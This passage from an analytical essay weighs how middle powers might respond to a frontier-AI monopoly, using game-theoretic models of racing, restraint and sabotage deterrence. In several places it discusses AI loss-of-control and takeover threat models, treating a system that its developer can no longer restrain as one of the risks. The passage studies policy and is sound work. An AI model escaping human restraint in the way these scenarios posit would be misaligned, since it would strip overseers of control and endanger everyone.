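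Leverage over supplies also works slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting its machines, the chips already in data centres would keep running. The embargo would hurt a holder that expected to keep needing new factories for years, but would do little against one that could achieve its aims in six months with the chips it had.

For now, many countries gain influence by dealing with both superpowers. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for AI supply chains, and three weeks later became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. The US State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while they substantively support a competing vision. A frontier AI monopoly would end such bargaining.

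### Does integration create leverage?

Some writers want middle powers to make themselves necessary before they have to withhold anything. Chatham House suggests they offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in exchange for guaranteed long-term access. Leicht has proposed a closer arrangement, in which American laboratories supply the models and European manufacturers supply industrial data and expertise, so that each side would lose if the other left.

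The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, thinks this would bring Europe "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". In her view, the important question is who controls the combined system once the factory and the model are inseparable. A contract promising Europe a fair share does not settle that question, because the American side could change the terms later.

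Growing integration could reduce one partner's leverage over the other. Suppose a European manufacturer and an American laboratory would each lose 10 by ending their partnership. After five years, the manufacturer has rebuilt its production around the laboratory's model and would lose 50. The laboratory has learned what it needed from the manufacturer's data and would lose only 5. Each still needs the other, but the laboratory can now demand much better terms. If the manufacturer kept its data on its own machines and could switch models within a month, the two losses might stay close to equal.

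Forethought is more hopeful. It argues that AI creates economic value only in combination with factories, expertise, brands and human labour, so their owners may keep much of the gain. Several AI companies might also sell similar products, which would hold prices down. A monopoly would remove that second reason and strengthen Caffarra's objection. Her remedy is for Europe to build its own computing and software, which brings back the problem of cost.

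The dispute is mainly about who gets the money, but it also matters for states' survival. A country whose factories can't run without a foreign model gives the model's owner another way to coerce it.

### Relying on open-weight models

Open-weight models are the cheapest form of self-help, and almost any state with suitable hardware can use them. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* puts the price of MiniMax M2.5, a popular Chinese model, at $1.15 per million output tokens, compared with $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. Such models also limit what frontier companies can charge, which helps even countries that never use them.

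oiip's *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, argues that only the United States and China are in a race where being first matters. Everyone else can get AI that is good enough without building frontier models, because open models follow the frontier as if attached to it by a rubber band. The institute adds that this holds only for the time being. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, likewise think middle powers should compete to adopt frontier AI well in their governments and economies.

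"Good enough" AI is easier to define for business than for defence. A tax office can use last year's model without much harm, but Leicht argues in *Import Imperatives* that a country with weaker AI than its attackers has an unacceptable security deficit. Those attackers may include criminals with stolen models as well as foreign states. This objection is strongest if small differences in AI decide who wins in cyberspace, but nobody has established that they do.

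Open-weight models are a good hedge against losing access to a commercial service, because a country can keep the copies it has, but they offer much less protection against a monopoly that prevents new open-weight models from appearing.

### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose threatening sabotage to deter a bid for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

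Sabotaging a frontier AI project should cost far less than building a competing one. The United States, China and Russia could threaten sabotage most credibly, and a few middle powers with strong intelligence services might manage milder forms, such as cyberattacks.

The main objection is that the same threat could start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests that China or Russia might launch a limited attack if an American superintelligence project seemed likely to undermine its nuclear deterrent. It might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, believing it could keep the war limited. The attacker would have to strike before the system was finished, when it was least certain what the system could do. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

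They doubt that a state could avoid this danger through secrecy, because the project would need huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Tight security could even make an attack more likely, because a rival that cannot steal the research may have no way to avoid falling behind except sabotage.

Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore need an attack to be likely enough to deter but limited enough not to start a war. Suppose the threat of sabotage usually works, but each year carries a 3 percent chance of an incident that leads to a major war. The risk of such a war over ten years is about 26 percent. A government might still prefer that risk to certain domination, but it would be hard to justify as a way to avoid a 10 percent chance of domination.

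### What if every state helps itself?

Premise 4 is about one state's decision, but other states can follow the same rule. If the United States and China each build frontier AI because neither can trust the other, they are in a race. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a race undermines the security it is meant to protect.

One argument against a national race to superintelligence accepts its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. On those assumptions, the race could provoke a war, as rivals try to stop the leader. It could also lead to a loss of control, meaning that the developer could no longer restrain a system stronger than any army. Competition makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety work. Even if the developer kept control and the project protected the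 country from foreign rivals, the few people in charge would have an overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens and could end the freedom the project was meant to defend.

A state might see all this and still race. In an example from *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent risk that China will build it, which the United States considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because that is the smaller risk.

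Katzke and Futerman reply that this depends on what each side expects of the other. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does, but to race if the other races. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let *q* be the probability that the rival holds back. Restraint is then the better choice if

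10*q* > 2*q* + 1(1 − *q*)

which is true whenever *q* is above one ninth, or about 11 percent. Inspections would not have to be perfect to provide that much confidence. But the result depends on how good mutual restraint is. If it were worth 3 instead of 10, *q* would have to be above 50 percent.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show when a race has this form and when it is a true prisoner's dilemma. Two identical countries choose between normal and accelerated development. The country that gets there first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c* for the added danger. A country that develops normally while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is below one half. Each will accelerate even against a cautious rival if

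(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

With illustrative values of *A* = 100, *B* = 40 and *x* = 0.2, a country gains 18 by accelerating against a cautious rival. If the shared loss is 10, both accelerate, although both would be better off if neither did. If the loss is 30, mutual caution becomes stable, as long as each believes the other will be cautious. Diplomacy alone can solve only the second case. In the first, the countries would also have to shrink the prize or increase the punishment for racing.

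### Four worlds of racing and restraint

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, drop the assumption that the rivals are equal. Their two players, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each choose to race or to pause. If the winner keeps control of its system, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. If the winner loses control, both states get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, and one that paused has none. The paper bases the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers and calls the figure very uncertain.

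Racing improves a state's chance of winning. With equal rivals and fairly little doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, a state that races against a pausing rival raises its chance from 50 to about 82 percent. If *W* = 1, pausing together is worth 0.5 to each. Racing against the pausing rival is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*)

The state therefore pauses if *C* is above about 1.6, meaning it considers a loss of control more than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It pauses while the rival races only if *C* is above about 8.9. The same formulas give different results when the Frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning if both act alike.

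| World | What the two states do | When it occurs, if the winner takes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Equal rivals, *C* below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause if each trusts the other, and otherwise both race | Equal rivals, *C* between 1.6 and 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause, even without trust | Equal rivals, *C* above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner pauses and the Laggard races | Frontrunner a 90 percent favourite, *C* between about 1.0 and 3.7 |

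Restraint is in a state's own interest when it fears losing control of AI much more than it values winning. Restraint also becomes easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. With *W* at 0.7 instead of 1, equal rivals would pause together at a *C* of only 0.8. More doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because racing then raises the chance of winning by less.

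Roussel and colleagues think governments' fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of national AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence about *C*, because a government can fund a safety institute and still consider losing the race worse than the danger the institute studies. The paper is also a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

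After a "pause" in this model, one state still eventually develops superintelligence, but does so safely. If both states pause and the Frontrunner has a 90 percent chance of winning, the Laggard has a 90 percent chance of ending up at the Frontrunner's mercy. The Laggard accepts this only if it considers uncontrolled AI far worse. A realist could therefore agree with every formula and still say that a safe race leaves the Laggard in the position the self-help argument warns against.

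The model has two players, so little about middle powers follows directly from it, but Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make restraint less likely. A coalition that started its own frontier project would add a player, probably a Laggard, the player most tempted to cut corners. If the project persuaded Washington or Beijing that restraint was hopeless, it could turn a Trust world into a Preemption world.

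### Comparing the risks

Suppose a middle power believes there is a 10 percent chance that the holder of a monopoly will abuse it badly enough to end the country's independence. Without a monopoly, it expects a race with a 6 percent chance of domination by a rival and an 8 percent chance of a loss of control. All these numbers are illustrative. If the two disasters exclude each other, the race carries a total risk of

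6 + 8 = 14 percent

The monopoly is then safer by 4 percentage points. If the risk of abuse is 15 percent instead, the race is safer by 1 point. Under Premise 4, the country would have to refuse in both cases, even though refusing makes it less safe in the first.

Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The holder might lose control of its own AI even without competitors. If that risk were 5 percent, a monopoly with a 10 percent risk of abuse would have a total risk of 15 percent, and the race would be slightly safer. The disasters may also differ in severity, since a dominated country might recover its freedom but a loss of control could kill everyone. If the country counts a loss of control as twice as bad as domination or abuse, the race scores 6 + 2 × 8 = 22, which is worse than a monopoly whose only risk is a 15 percent chance of abuse.

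Nobody can know the risk of abuse, but the other two numbers are also unknown. Uncertainty about both options is a reason for the country to stay able to reverse its choice, but does not by itself favour refusal.

Self-help also changes the risks a country faces. Suppose the country joins a pooled frontier project, which halves its risk of domination from 6 to 3 percent but intensifies the race, raising the risk of a loss of control from 8 to 12 percent. Its total risk rises from 14 to 15 percent. States outside the project face the extra danger without any of the protection. Leverage over supplies is less likely to intensify the race, because it adds no new developer. A country could also keep that leverage after joining a monopoly, whereas the charter would forbid a separate frontier project. If its leverage had an even chance of preventing abuse, a 15 percent risk of abuse would fall to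 7.5 percent, well below the 14 percent total risk in the race.

Mutual restraint is an alternative to both a monopoly and a race. The arguments of Katzke and Futerman and of Roussel and colleagues favour it, and it would leave no single holder to trust. If an inspected halt carried a total risk of 7 percent from cheating and accidents, it would be better than either. A government has a good reason to refuse a monopoly if it thinks such a halt is achievable, but if it expects the halt to collapse, it must still compare the monopoly with the race.

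### A leading state and a state that could never build

The race does not threaten every country equally. Assume that the risk of a loss of control is 8 percent for all of them, but that their risk of domination by the winner varies:

| State | Risk of domination in a race | Total risk of a race | Safer if abuse risk is 10 percent | Safer if abuse risk is 15 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1 percent | 9 percent | Race | Race |
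| Middle power | 6 percent | 14 percent | Monopoly | Race |
| State that could never build frontier AI | 12 percent | 20 percent | Monopoly | Monopoly |

The leading state has the best reason to follow premise 4, because it would lose the most by handing over its systems. Its own caution also affects how dangerous the race is. But whether it prefers a monopoly depends on who would run it. If the leading state controlled the project, it might put the risk of abuse at 2 percent and prefer the monopoly to a race with a 9 percent risk. It would then be offering other states an arrangement that it would refuse if it were in their position.

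A state that could never build frontier AI cannot practice self-help in the full sense. If it refuses the charter and the monopoly goes ahead anyway, it faces the same holder, but as an outsider, perhaps with a 25 percent risk of abuse instead of 15. If no monopoly forms, it faces the 20 percent risk of a race that it cannot influence. Its signature alone doesn't determine whether a monopoly forms, so it has little to gain by refusing.

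Many such states acting together have more influence, because the holder would want their help finding secret projects. They could refuse to sign until the charter gave them a say in running the systems or some physical control over them. They would be using self-help, but to get better terms for depending on the holder.
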